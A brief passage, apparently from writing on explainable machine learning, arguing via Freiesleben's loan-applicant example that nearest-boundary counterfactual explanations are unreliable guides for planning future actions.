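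The nearest crossing is much less reliable for planning what to do next. Freiesleben describes an applicant who spends five years following the bank's advice to raise her salary and pay off a loan. The bank refuses her again, because she is now older or because it has replaced the classifier.
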